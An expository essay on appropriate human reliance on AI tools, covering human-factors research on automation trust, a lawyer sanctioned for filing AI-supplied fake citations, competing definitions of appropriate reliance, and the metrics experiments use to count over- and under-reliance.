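# Appropriate reliance on AI tools and the professional duties of verification and independent judgment

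## Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse: the human-factors background

Appropriate reliance on an AI tool means adopting its output when it is right and not when it is wrong. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers first developed it for autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. They now use it to measure how well people make decisions when an AI system advises them. Lawyers, doctors and judges who use AI also have professional duties, including a duty to verify. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) argues that lawyers' duties of review and verification reduce to appropriate reliance.

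In June 2025 a lawyer, Steven Feldman, asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark claim against his client. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. A co-defendant's lawyer found eight more that existed but did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla tried to reconstruct how this had happened. By his own account, Feldman no longer subscribed to the main legal databases because he found them too expensive, and he "didn't have the time" to use them at a law library. He searched with Google and with vLex, a research service with some AI features. When vLex gave only part of a citation he looked up the rest, but when it gave a full one he "trusted" it. He then had AI programs review the brief three times and never checked the citations himself.

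Two more filings with false citations followed. Failla struck the client's papers and entered a default judgment against the client. In October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

Failla did not object to AI in legal research as such. She held that even if she believed Feldman's whole account, he would still have broken Rule 11, the federal rule that requires a reasonable inquiry before filing, because he submitted cases without reading them. Most of the cases in the brief were real, but by that reasoning, submitting a real case he had not read was also a breach. This raises the question of whether reliance on a tool is proper because the output turned out to be right or because the professional had good grounds for using it.

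### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Long before chatbots, human-factors researchers noticed that when a machine takes over most of a job, a person is left to monitor it and do the parts that the designers could not automate. The person's skills fade from lack of practice, but those skills matter most on the rare occasions when the machine fails.

In their 1997 review *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into four kinds. One kind, *use*, is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot for the cruise and takes back the controls to land. Trust, workload and risk all influence that decision, but Parasuraman and Riley thought use was difficult to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

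*Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, in which the operator stops monitoring it properly or lets it distort a decision. Lee and See give two examples in their 2004 review, *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance*. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

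*Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The most common cause, according to Parasuraman and Riley, is false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones when hazards are rare. Suppose that an alarm detects 99% of hazards and sounds falsely in only 5% of safe periods, and that a hazard is present in one period out of a thousand. In 100,000 periods, the alarm will sound for 99 of the 100 hazards and in about 4,995 of the 99,900 safe periods, so only about one alarm in fifty is real. An operator who starts to ignore or disable the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will also miss the real warnings. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who trade off misses against false alarms without considering how rare the hazard is.

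*Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who remain. In one of the paper's cases, a transit authority's managers refused to let train operators take manual control in bad weather, and this policy contributed to a collision. Abuse can in turn lead to misuse and disuse, since operators left with only the tasks that weren't automated have little reason to monitor the machine well.

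Research on AI kept two of the four terms under new names. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, equate over-reliance with misuse and define it as accepting incorrect advice; under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, is their equivalent of disuse. Something changed in the translation. Misuse in 1997 described how a person supervised a machine over time, whereas over-reliance in an AI experiment is usually a count of wrong answers that people accepted. Abuse has no counterpart in the newer pair, so a firm that gives its junior lawyers an AI tool and too few hours to check its work does not show up in the count except through their mistakes. (Rival definitions of "appropriate" exist, and the choice between them matters a good deal for professionals.)

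### Why trust does not settle reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. They connect the two through a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a tool (its last ten citations were good) shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude inclines the person to form an intention (to use it for the next brief), and the person acts on that intention if circumstances permit.

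People don't always rely on automation they trust. An operator may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. If two nurses trust a dosage calculator equally, the one who is more confident in mental arithmetic may still not use it. People can also rely on automation they don't trust. Eckhardt and colleagues imagine a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, because of a bad experience with it. The judge may still base sentences on its scores for lack of an alternative, or to pass on some of the responsibility. Feldman's testimony includes both trust and other reasons for reliance. He trusted vLex's full citations, but he was also short of time and had no database at hand.

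Trust influences reliance, and recent measurements suggest that the influence is large. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people worked through tasks with AI assistance and stated their level of trust as they went. The researchers grouped the interactions by the person's most recently stated trust level. Across the task settings, trust correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer. The correlation with over-reliance was weaker, at 0.50 to 0.78, and under-reliance fell as trust rose (−0.74 to −0.90). However, these correlations describe groups, and averaging everyone at a given trust level removes most of the individual differences that Parasuraman and Riley thought made the use of automation so hard to predict.

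Differences between individuals are harder to interpret. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of its failures and the others caught 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, reaches a compatible conclusion. It argues that a trust score, high or low, cannot by itself establish good judgment, which depends on whether people adjust their trust to the evidence about the tool and act in a way that suits the risk of the task.

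### How trust can fit a tool

How well trust matches an automated system's capabilities may be more useful to examine than the amount of trust, and Lee and See distinguish several aspects of this match.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the tool can do. If a program misses about one fracture in twenty, a radiologist who expects that rate is well calibrated. Expecting it to miss only one in a thousand would be overtrust, and expecting it to miss half would be distrust.

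*Resolution* is how finely trust separates more capable tools from less capable ones. Williams cites studies of earlier AI models in which general-purpose chatbots answered 58% to 82% of case-law queries incorrectly, while commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17% to 33%. The studies used different methods, so the difference between these ranges is not a reliable measure of the gap between the tools. Still, a lawyer who felt about equally confident in both kinds of tool had poor resolution, even if that level of confidence was right on average across the two.

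*Specificity* has two forms. Trust has high *functional specificity* when it follows the strengths and weaknesses of a tool's separate functions. For example, a lawyer might let a chatbot tidy the grammar of a brief but personally check every authority it supplies. Feldman made a similar distinction, since he knew that vLex was weak on citations and looked up the partial ones. But he chose which citations to check by how complete they looked, which does not show whether a case exists.

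*Temporal specificity* means that trust follows changes in capability over time or from one situation to another. The Royal Majesty's crew lacked it, since their trust did not fall when the navigation system failed. With AI tools, the change can be hard to see. Williams points out that performance often shifts within a single named version of a model, so experience from the spring may mislead in the autumn. Even if a tool stays the same, its correct answers can become outdated when a legislature amends a statute.

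Appropriate trust in a tool requires information about it, and Lee and See distinguish three kinds. *Performance* is the tool's record, *process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and *purpose* is what its designers built it for. Trust based on only one of these can be volatile. A lawyer's confidence in a chatbot typically comes from performance alone, judged from a small, unsystematic sample. Even with excellent information about performance, users who know that a tool errs one time in twenty still do not know which answers are wrong.

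### Complacency and automation bias

People who work with automation that nearly always works tend to stop checking it. Researchers call this *complacency*, and a doctor shows it when she only glances at an X-ray because the software has flagged nothing. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount the evidence against it, as when a doctor sees what looks like a fracture but accepts the software's "normal" result.

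Complacency has less to do with laziness than the name implies. Parasuraman and Riley describe flight-simulator experiments in which people watched for engine malfunctions. When people did the monitoring by hand, they detected over 70%. When automation took over the monitoring, people with other tasks detected far fewer, while those with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise conclude from a wider set of studies that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. That describes a busy law office or hospital ward fairly well. In the simulator experiments, complacency was also greatest when the automation's reliability never varied. People may therefore check a steadily improving tool less, and may be more likely to miss its remaining errors.

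In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure of a tool after a run of correct operation. In their account, incorrect advice triggers automation bias, and the tool's failure to raise something it should have reveals complacency.

The older literature uses "commission" and "omission" for the *user's* errors. A pilot commits an error of commission by following a wrong instruction, and one of omission by overlooking a problem that the automation did not flag. *Automation*, a NASA report on decision aids, counts participants' "commission errors" in this sense. Williams instead applies the words to the tool's output, and they have that meaning from here on. An error of commission is something false in the output, such as an invented citation, and an error of omission is something missing from it, such as a controlling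 case.

### Advice, and output that waits for a reader

Most experiments on reliance borrow their design from research on how people take advice. In the *judge-advisor* set-up, which Eckhardt and colleagues trace to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), a person (the "judge") first decides alone, then receives advice, then decides again. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether someone who agrees with the AI followed its advice or would have reached the same conclusion anyway. The design suits a doctor who reads a scan before looking at the software's reading, but it is less suited to a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a first draft, because the lawyer has no initial answer to keep or abandon.

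A chatbot's draft is easier to check than an autopilot's actions. An autopilot moves the aircraft while the pilot watches, and the pilot may learn of an error only from its effects. Lee and See consider trust important partly because it replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical. A chatbot's draft stays on a screen until somebody uses it, so, as Williams observes, a lawyer can examine the output before relying on it, while an airline pilot cannot. Feldman could have checked his 60 citations by finding each case in a database and reading it, which is simple but tedious. His three rounds of AI review did not replace that check, because each used a program to review text he had not checked himself. The advantage disappears when a tool acts without waiting for review, for instance by sending an email it has just drafted.

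A lawyer's ability to check the tool's output also depends on the kind of error. A search will expose an invented case, but a controlling case that the tool missed does not appear in the text, and Williams notes that the only way to find it is to redo the research the tool was meant to do. A lawyer who skips that research is trusting the tool much as a pilot trusts automation.

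## What makes an act of reliance appropriate

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI and found that researchers still disagree about what the term means. Under the usual definition, a lawyer who cites a real case supplied by a chatbot without reading it has done nothing wrong. Judge Failla would disagree, and one of the rival definitions is much closer to the judge's view.

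### Three definitions

Under the *case-by-case definition*, a person relies appropriately if and only if she adopts an output that is right or declines one that is wrong. Williams applies this definition to lawyers "output by output".

The case-by-case definition of appropriate reliance ignores a user's reasons for accepting or rejecting the tool's answer, as well as the answer she gives in place of a rejected one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with a tool that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when the tool is right, and the rest of the time they choose for themselves. Without the tool, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With it, Avery reaches 82% (the tool's 10%, plus 80% of the remaining 90%) and Blake 55%. Both rely on the tool almost perfectly by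 the case-by-case definition, although Blake is wrong nearly half the time. By the same definition, a lawyer who replaces an invented case with an irrelevant one has relied on the tool appropriately.

The *performance definition* judges a person's pattern of reliance over many cases by its results. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2008 paper by Wang and colleagues, which discusses a machine that is right 99% of the time and a person working with it who is right 50% of the time. Wang and colleagues think the person should always rely on the machine, because that improves the results. *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance* (Talone, 2019) gives a more general definition, in which the appropriate pattern is the one most likely to give the best joint performance.

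Schemmer and colleagues set a different standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, or $P_{H\&AI} > \max(P_H, P_{AI})$, where $P$ is performance, $H$ the person and $AI$ the tool. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some studies use an easier test, which requires only that the pair do better than the person alone. If Wang's 50% person reached 90% with the machine's help, the pair would pass the easier test but fail the stricter ones, because the machine would have done better by itself.

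Under the *evidential definition*, reliance on an output is appropriate to the extent that the evidence available at the time supports it. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask when reliance is "epistemically warranted rather than behaviourally induced", that is, based on adequate grounds rather than, for instance, the tool's confident tone. Fok and Weld propose a version they call *strategy-graded reliance*, in which a person accepts the AI's recommendation when she has reason to expect the AI to outperform her, and otherwise rejects it.

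Much then depends on the basis for that expectation. The tool's past record may be enough to justify following it, but someone who goes by the record alone will either always or never follow the tool, and so can't do better than the more accurate of the two, person or tool. Considering the details of each case can improve on that. In Fok and Weld's example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. The recommendation itself can also help. If a screening program almost never raises a false alarm, a doctor might accept its positive results and scrutinise only the negative ones.

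Evidence can also go out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a formal account of when AI systems may act on the messages they receive, describes an agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft form and records that it is ready, and then she edits a required field. The check may still be true of the old draft, but it does not justify submitting the new one. A lawyer who checks every citation in a brief and then asks a chatbot to tighten the prose has the same problem.

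### Four test cases

Wang's example of a tool that is 99% accurate and a person who is 50% accurate shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the tool's ten errors follow no pattern, and the person's mistakes are independent of the tool's. The two will disagree on about 500 questions, and the tool will be right on about 495 of them. If the person keeps her own answer whenever they disagree, she will correct about five of the tool's errors and introduce about 495 new ones. If she always follows the tool, she will get 990 questions right.

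By Wang's and Talone's standard, following the tool is appropriate every time. By the case-by-case definition, she relies appropriately 990 times and over-relies ten times, although she does the same thing for the same reason each time. By Schemmer and colleagues' definition, her reliance isn't appropriate, because her score of 990 only equals what the tool would score alone. Schemmer and colleagues set such cases aside, however, and concentrate on tools whose errors people can sometimes recognise. Raees and Papangelis would also reject her reliance, because they think people who follow an accurate system on everything may perform well but are "merely complying".

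Yet this kind of compliance can raise the case-by-case score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. The share of trials in which they relied appropriately rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when the researchers broke the advice down by type of input and added explanations. But people were following the AI more often, and were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Anyone who had followed it every time would have scored 75%.

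The evidential definition seems to favour following Wang's machine, since its record is evidence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses a strong form of this argument, that a user should replace her own reasons with the verdict of a system that reliably outperforms her, because mixing in her own judgment risks lowering her accuracy. Lange rejects that conclusion, partly because the system may have missed something the user knows, and thinks she should weigh its output together with her own reasons. In practice, she should defer by default unless the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise, she should follow the 99% tool.

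Schmidt, Putora and Fijten argue in *Philosophy & Technology* that a doctor who forms a true belief from an opaque AI system's output is merely lucky, and so does not have knowledge, even if she has evidence that the system is reliable. That may be correct, but people often have to act on less than knowledge. If a tool is right 99% of the time and a doctor is right 50% of the time, it would be hard to defend her preferring her own judgment with no particular reason to doubt the tool.

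The definitions also give different results when two lawyers file identical, correct AI-drafted briefs but only one of them checked the citations. Under the case-by-case definition, their reliance is equally appropriate. They also performed equally well on this filing, although over a career the habit of not checking would let false citations through. Both signed their briefs, but Williams points out that a lawyer who certifies a filing takes personal responsibility for it without asserting that she relied on her tools appropriately. The lawyers differ in their grounds for accepting the citations. Karnatak and colleagues similarly compare a user who accepts a correct output after examining the evidence with one who accepts it because cues in the interface encourage deference.

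If the lawyer who did not check knew that the tool's citations had been real 99% of the time, she had decent support for relying on it for a single low-stakes answer, but weak support for relying on it for a brief. If each citation independently has a 1% chance of being invented, a brief with 60 citations has about a 45% chance ($1 - 0.99^{60}$) of containing at least one invented citation.

In an analogy from a post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog, if it is wrong to serve someone a glass of petrol instead of whiskey, it is also wrong to serve a glass that one is justified in believing contains petrol. The lawyer had weaker evidence that something was wrong, but she too took a risk that a good outcome does not excuse.

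Careful people can also be unlucky. Suppose that software marks a chest scan as normal. The doctor examines the images herself, compares them with the patient's previous scan and asks a colleague, and all three checks support the software's reading. The patient turns out to have a tumour too small to show up. The doctor over-relied by the case-by-case definition, but not by the evidential definition, since no check available to her would have revealed the error. The performance definition applies to her routine rather than to a single case, so one miss does not make the routine inappropriate if it produces the best results overall.

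The same can happen when a professional rejects an output. A program recommends a common antibiotic, but the patient tells the doctor about a bad reaction to a similar drug, which is missing from the records the program used. The doctor prescribes something else. Tests later show that the patient has no allergy and that the program's choice was the best. Judged case by case, this counts as under-reliance, but the doctor was right to reject the recommendation given what she knew. Her decision falls under the last of Lange's exceptions because she had evidence that the program did not have.

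Whether an output is right and whether a person is justified in relying on it are therefore separate matters:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliance justified** | The lawyer who checked her citations | The doctor misled by an error that no check could reveal |
| **Reliance unjustified** | The lawyer who checked nothing and was lucky | Feldman, who filed invented cases without checking them |

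The case-by-case definition sorts these people by column and the evidential definition sorts them by row, so the verdicts differ for the lucky lawyer and the unlucky doctor. An experiment that recorded only the columns would rate the lawyer above the doctor. Failla's reading of Rule 11, like much of the law of negligence, goes by the row. (Rejections would need a table of their own, in which the antibiotic case is a justified rejection of a right answer.)

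### The hindsight objection

Nobody can directly follow the instruction to rely on an output when it is right, because a person would first have to know whether it was right, and then she would not need the tool. Fok and Weld raise this objection to the case-by-case definition, which they call *outcome-graded reliance*. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome was unlucky.

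They also imagine two loan applications that are identical in every detail. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. By the case-by-case definition, the bank relied appropriately on one prediction and over-relied on the other, although it had no way to tell them apart. In another example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Under the definition, this reliance is inappropriate on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, even though following the AI seems obviously sensible.

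The objection has less force where a person can find out whether an output is right before using it. A lawyer can look up each case that a chatbot cites and keep only those that exist and support her point. But she is then following an evidential rule, which is to check the output and act on what she finds. This rule also works only for errors of commission.

A defender of the case-by-case definition can reply that it is meant for scoring decisions afterwards, not for advising people how to make them. Researchers can calculate the score because they have the correct answers, which participants lack. Teachers likewise mark exams by whether the answers are correct, even though "write down the correct answer" would be useless guidance for students. Luck tends to even out over many questions, so if one group accepts more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones than another group, it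 has probably judged the outputs better.

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance case by case, calculating how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were initially right resist wrong advice. They describe a perfect result on both measures as a theoretical goal that people will most likely never reach in practice.

The reply works, but if the definition is only a score, professionals can't use it to decide what to do, and no one can use it to judge whether a particular act of reliance was reasonable. Courts and disciplinary bodies mostly deal with particular acts. If they punished over-reliance in the case-by-case sense, they would punish the careful doctor but not the lucky lawyer.

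A score also requires an answer key. Experimenters usually have one because they choose the questions. In legal work, as Williams notes, people often disagree about the correct answer, which can depend on the jurisdiction, doctrine and the client's strategy.

Even for researchers, the score can be misleading about what went wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points to experiments in which people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on the AI too little. But when researchers counted the errors case by case, most came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on the AI too much.

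The same results can suggest that people rely on a tool both too much and too little. Suppose a tool answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and people accept 75 of its right answers and 18 of its wrong ones. They get 77 questions right. Of their 23 mistakes, 18 count as over-reliance, but they did worse than the tool only because they overrode it seven times, which fixed two errors and introduced five. If a manager saw the 18 cases of over-reliance and told them to follow the tool less, their results would probably get worse unless they also learned to spot its errors. Guo and colleagues avoid this contradiction by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

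### Random and systematic errors

How well people can learn to spot a tool's errors depends partly on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer and colleagues, following Talone, distinguish *systematic errors*, which follow a pattern that people can identify, from *random errors*, which don't. If all of a tool's errors are random and undetectable, a person should always follow the tool if it is more accurate than she is on average, and never if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when some of the errors are systematic.

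Wang's pair also illustrates this. If the tool's errors are random, the person can do no better than follow it on all 1,000 questions and get 990 right. Now suppose the questions are about scans, and the tool's ten errors are on the only ten scans of patients with metal implants. If the person knows this, she can read those ten herself. At her usual 50% she will get about five right, for a total of about 995, which is better than either could do alone. Following the tool every time is no longer the best policy, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

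A pattern in a tool's reliability is of little use to people who do not know about it. Talone tested this in a virtual-reality simulation in which participants watched the perimeter of an area while a robot teammate searched inside it for target objects. The robot was right 90% of the time in some environments and 10% in others. Compared with participants who received minimal information about the robot's reliability, those who received complete information, including what affected it, relied on the robot more when it was doing well and less when it was doing badly. Raising the stakes of the robot's mistakes did not change how appropriately participants relied on it. This suggests that knowing where a tool fails may help professionals more than being reminded that failure is serious.

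Whether an error is random can also depend on what the observer knows. The loan default was random to the bank because nothing in the application predicted it, but someone who knew the borrower was about to lose a job might have expected it. Similarly, the doctor in the antibiotic case had information about the patient that the program lacked.

Legal chatbots make some systematic errors. Williams cites research in which the risks were greatest for litigants in lower courts or less prominent jurisdictions and for those seeking more complex legal information. A New York judge has complained that AI-generated filings ignore controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division. A lawyer who knows this has reason to be more suspicious of a chatbot's account of local case law than of its summary of a famous Supreme Court decision.

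From such patterns she can tell where errors are more likely, but not which citations are false. To find those she has to look up every citation, which works even if the false ones are scattered at random, because she does not need to recognise them first. The doctor with the chest scan had no equivalent check. She could compare the software's reading with the images, the earlier scan and a colleague's opinion, but none of these revealed the tumour.

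## How experiments count right and wrong reliance

To score reliance case by case, researchers need to know whether the AI's advice was right and what the person did with it. Most also record the person's answer before showing the advice (the judge-advisor set-up), as 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Researchers use three different schemes to label these combinations, so the same behaviour can count as heavy over-reliance in one paper and mild over-reliance in another.

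### Eight combinations, three sets of labels

Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture. On her own she gets 75 right, and an AI tool gets 85 right. Both are right on 65, only the doctor on 10, only the tool on 20, and neither on 5. After seeing the tool's advice, she switches to its answer in 12 of the 20 cases where only the tool was right, and keeps her own answer in 7 of the 10 cases where only she was right. She changes nothing where the two already agreed, so she finishes with 84 right answers (65 + 12 + 7).

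| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | X-rays | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
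| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 65 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

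The labels come from Raees and Papangelis, who found that ten experiments used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. All three views score outcomes without accounting for the doctor's reasons.

Under the *traditional view*, only the advice and the final answer matter. The five X-rays that the doctor and the tool both misread therefore count as over-reliance, although she would have misread them without the tool. The labels also work poorly when a question has more than two possible answers. If a patient has a cold, but the tool says dengue fever and the doctor decides on influenza, this would count as over-reliance in the table even though she rejected the advice.

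Schemmer and colleagues' *appropriateness view* covers only the four combinations in which only the person or only the AI was right at the start. They call over-reliance "incorrect AI reliance" and under-reliance "incorrect self-reliance".

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, introduced the *dominance view* to measure how much an AI system sways people's judgment, for better or worse. Here, "over-reliance" means giving up one's own answer for the AI's, even if the AI is right, and "under-reliance" means abandoning an answer that the person and the AI shared. The doctor changed her mind on 15 of the 100 X-rays, 12 times for the better and 3 times for the worse, so her 12 good switches are "beneficial over-reliance". The dominance strength is 15/100, or 0.15, and the dominance orientation is (12 − 3)/15, or +0.6.

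*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, pairs each combination with a bias that might contribute to it. Automation bias is paired with switching to wrong advice, and aversion to algorithms with rejecting wrong advice. A single case can't establish either bias. For example, a doctor who keeps a correct reading against the tool's advice may simply see the fracture and have no aversion to algorithms.

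### Two rates

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the four combinations they count in two rates. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer, out of all those where the person was first wrong and the AI right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of all those where the person was first right and the AI wrong. For the doctor:

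$$RAIR = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}} = \frac{12}{12+8} = 0.60$$

$$RSR = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{incorrect AI reliance}} = \frac{7}{7+3} = 0.70$$

Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer from the start. If the doctor sees a fracture, the tool reports a fracture and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the tool or on herself. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that reliance is involved at all if she drops an answer that matches the tool's. They also see an ethical difference between a person who made a mistake because of the AI's advice and one who would have made it anyway.

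Counting cases where people already agreed with the advice can make them look better at judging it than they are. The doctor ended up with the right answer on 77 of the 85 X-rays that the tool read correctly, or 91%. But she had 65 of the 85 right before she saw the advice. Her first answer was wrong on the other 20, and she accepted the advice on 12 of them.

The choice of cases changes the verdict on the doctor's mistakes:

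| What the mistakes are divided by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice (traditional) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 8 of 85 (9%) |
| Only the cases where one of the two was right (appropriateness) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All initial disagreements | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |

The last row follows formulas that Raees and Papangelis give in an appendix. By the traditional count, the doctor's main problem is accepting wrong advice, but by the other two it is rejecting right advice too often. Percentages from experiments that count differently are therefore not comparable, even when the papers all call them over-reliance.

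Leaving out the agreements makes sense for finding out what the advice changed, but it also leaves out the five X-rays on which the tool confirmed the doctor's mistake. Those cases matter to patients, because without that confirmation she might have hesitated, looked again or asked a colleague. Neither RAIR nor RSR would show the difference.

Campagner and colleagues also object that each rate is less precise than a figure based on all the cases, because it uses only some of them. The doctor's RSR depends on ten X-rays, so one more mistake among them would have lowered it from 0.70 to 0.60.

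### What the rates say about performance

The doctor did better with the tool than alone, at 84% against 75%, but slightly worse than the tool's 85%. Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for beating the AI, provided that nothing changes where the two already agree:

$$RSR \times IA > (1 - RAIR) \times CA$$

Here $IA$ is the number of cases where only the person was right at first, and $CA$ is the number where only the AI was right. The left side is the number of AI errors the person avoids, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers the person rejects. For the doctor these are 7 and 8, so she gets one fewer case right than the tool would alone.

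Her two rates describe how she handles disagreements, but the result also depends on how often she and the tool are each right when the other is wrong. Suppose instead that both were right about 75 X-rays, each was right about 10 that the other got wrong, and both were wrong about 5. With the same RAIR and RSR, she would get 88 right using the tool (75 + 6 + 7), while either alone would get 85.

Added together, the two rates also give a rough test of discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepted 60% of conflicting advice at random would have a RAIR of about 0.60 and an RSR of about 0.40, and any other rate of random switching would also give a sum of about 1. The doctor's rates add up to 1.30 because she switched in 60% of the cases where the tool was right and only 30% of those where it was wrong. A high RSR alone could just mean that a person rarely switches.

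### An experiment with fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tried out their measures on a task in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 199. Each participant judged two practice reviews with feedback, then 16 without it. For each review, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer and rating. They earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed payment.

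A control group of 100 saw only the verdict. The other 99 also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI and showed which verdict each word supported.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The explanations raised RAIR by about nine percentage points, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). The small drop in RSR could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). After the advice, accuracy fell by 1.6 points in the control group and rose by 2.5 points in the explanation group, and these changes differed significantly. But participants' final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first answers, so there was no complementary performance. By Schemmer and colleagues' definition, neither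 group relied appropriately.

In the control group, participants gave up a right answer about 28% of the time when the AI was wrong, and took up right advice about 30% of the time. They would have scored much the same by switching at random in three disagreements out of ten. The paper interprets the group's RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but the two rates together suggest otherwise. In the explanation group the rates were about 31% and 39%, which suggests some discrimination, though not much.

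Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the low RAIR as severe under-reliance is also open to question. On the reviews in the experiment, the AI was right only half the time, less often than the participants. If the control group had ignored it completely, their final accuracy would have been 55.5% instead of 53.9%. By the performance definition, under which appropriate reliance is whatever pattern gives the best results, the control group relied on the AI slightly too much.

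### What agreement, switching and trust scores miss

Many experiments report simpler measures. One of the most common is the *agreement rate*, which is how often the final answer matches the AI's. In the X-ray example, the doctor accepted eight of the tool's wrong answers and rejected eight of its right ones. These errors cancel out in the agreement rate, which is 85%, exactly the share of X-rays that the tool read correctly. The measure therefore makes it look as if she relied on the tool the right amount.

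Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculated how much decision accuracy can vary at a given agreement rate, the share of an AI's recommendations that a person follows. Suppose an AI gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven. If she follows the seven right ones, all ten of her decisions are right. If she follows the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four are right. Someone who follows seven without being able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones would average 58% accuracy ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$).

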